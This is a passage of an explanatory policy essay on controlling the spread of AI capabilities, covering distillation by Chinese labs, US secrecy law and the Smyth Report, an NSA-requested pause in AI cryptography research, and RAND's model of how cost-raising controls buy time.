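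Just Security argues that the official assessment could be more valuable than the sanctions, because it could help establish how much each Chinese lab relies on distillation. Sokhansanj wants such research to come before any stronger restrictions, and doubts that sanctions would stop distillation. Fudan University objects that the United States calls distillation theft when Chinese companies do it, even though the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released Kimi's weights, while Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

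Neither American bill could easily restrict capability that has already spread through a Chinese lab's open weights. Antitrust law also discourages American labs from warning one another about distillers, because their lawyers worry about sharing information with competitors. Just Security argues that narrow sharing of this kind would probably be lawful, and recommends that regulators say so, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014. This reform would be easy to make, and unlike new rights over a model's answers, it would not restrict honest competition.

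### When the state imposes secrecy

The strictest American secrecy law covers nuclear weapons, and no equivalent law covers AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The restriction can apply even to a private citizen who has never worked for the government.

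In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to get a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed much the same information, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional. American courts rarely let the government block publication in advance, because the First Amendment protects free speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel treated encryption source code as protected speech, though the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

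People can agree to give up some of this protection. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former intelligence officer's promise to let the CIA review his writing before publication. A government that wants AI researchers to keep quiet has a stronger legal position if it first gets them to accept security clearances, because it can then enforce the agreements they signed.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also allows the government to forbid inventors to disclose what they describe in a patent application. In 1978 the government issued a secrecy order for a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. Several thousand secrecy orders are in force at any time. They would rarely affect a frontier lab's training methods, because a lab that wants to keep a method secret has no reason to apply for a patent.

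#### The Smyth Report

Governments can also control a secret by publishing part of it. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, expected thousands of former workers and many journalists to start talking. They could discuss what was in the report, but everything else was to stay secret. Officials also thought that citizens of a democracy needed to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of what the report contained anyway.

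Groves wanted above all to protect advanced technical details. His critics thought even a general outline would save other countries time. The historian Michael Gordin judges that the critics were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of people new to the work.

Spies gave the Soviet Union many of the details it lacked for building an atomic bomb. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, which would have made it slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build a simple uranium bomb. But two spies passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union could fuel using poorer ore. The first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was a copy of that design. The stolen know-how therefore weakened a control on materials. A stolen AI training method could similarly weaken controls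 on chips by reducing the number of chips a follower needs.

### The pause in AI cryptography research

In late 2026, the American government faced a similar choice about what to reveal. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used to protect the internet. Both companies told the government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption.

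The NSA had also asked the labs to pause this research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so, according to a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources and carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less certain that every lab complied. He reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

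Reuters reports that the agency is considering further rules. The rules might require American security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, let the NSA see any important code-breaking results first, and make labs limit what customers can do in this area. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be mandatory or which agency would enforce them.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards against their use in new attacks. They did not mention a pause. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. But they agreed with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

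Like the Smyth Report, the statement discloses some information and keeps the rest secret. Defenders learned that they need to replace some encryption soon, and that the new standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Attackers learned this too, and also that AI models can find such weaknesses. This was probably worth revealing, because millions of organisations have to change their systems and can't do so in secret. The methods would help attackers much more than they would help a hospital trying to replace its software.

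The case for stopping the research altogether is much weaker. A result that nobody has found can't be stolen, and a short pause gives the government time to arrange better security. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. If Chinese labs keep working while American labs wait, two months would use up about two-thirds of that lead. Those estimates are for models in general, so the gap in code-breaking could be larger or smaller.

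Clearances would also exclude many of the people who do the work. Some foreign cryptographers fear that the government could classify their own research and forbid them to read it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves, and told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Sam Altman called code-breaking research a huge national security issue and said the government was right to decide who sees what.

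Soghoian is right about lasting control, but even a few months' delay is useful if organisations use it to replace vulnerable encryption. The secrecy around the government's role is harder to defend. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders can't tell whether it had good reasons for those decisions or applied the same standard to every lab.

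### How much time controls can buy

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models why restrictions of this kind tend to weaken. It assumes that people try to acquire a dangerous AI capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. Once a frontier lab has demonstrated the capability, the cost falls as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More groups then find it worth acquiring, even if government policy stays the same. Enforcement becomes harder as their number grows, and can eventually cost more than governments are able or willing to spend.

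Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today and the cost halves every eight months, which is how fast better algorithms have reduced the compute needed, according to the RAND study of insights. A control that makes the capability four times as expensive to reproduce then delays every group by two halvings, or 16 months.

| Months from now | Cost without the control | Cost with the control |
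|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 16 | $250 million | $1 billion |
| 32 | $63 million | $250 million |
| 48 | $16 million | $63 million |

More generally, a control that multiplies the cost by *k* buys this much time:

$$\text{delay in months} = 8 \times \log_2 k$$

Even a tenfold increase in cost delays the spread by only about 27 months. The control most affects groups that could only just afford the capability, since a rich state may pay $4 billion without hesitation and a criminal group can't afford even $16 million.

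Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain a capability permanently. Containment doesn't inevitably fail in his model, because failure requires several conditions to hold at once and governments can influence some of them. For example, they can choose enforcement whose cost doesn't rise much with the number of groups. If watching one group costs $5 million a year, watching 400 costs $2 billion. Checking orders at a few dozen suppliers of a necessary material costs much less, however many groups want to buy it.

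This deliberately simplified model shows how falling costs can weaken a control, but it does not predict how long any real control will last. If progress in algorithms slowed, a control would last longer. If a lab leaked a complete recipe, the cost could fall suddenly rather than gradually.

Sytsma mainly advises using the time to secure whatever attackers would need to turn an AI capability into harm. The history of nuclear weapons supports this advice. The basic designs have been public for decades, but only nine states have the bomb, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. To guard against biological weapons, governments could similarly require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Cyberattacks need few scarce materials, so defenders have to repair software and replace weak encryption before attackers have equally capable models.
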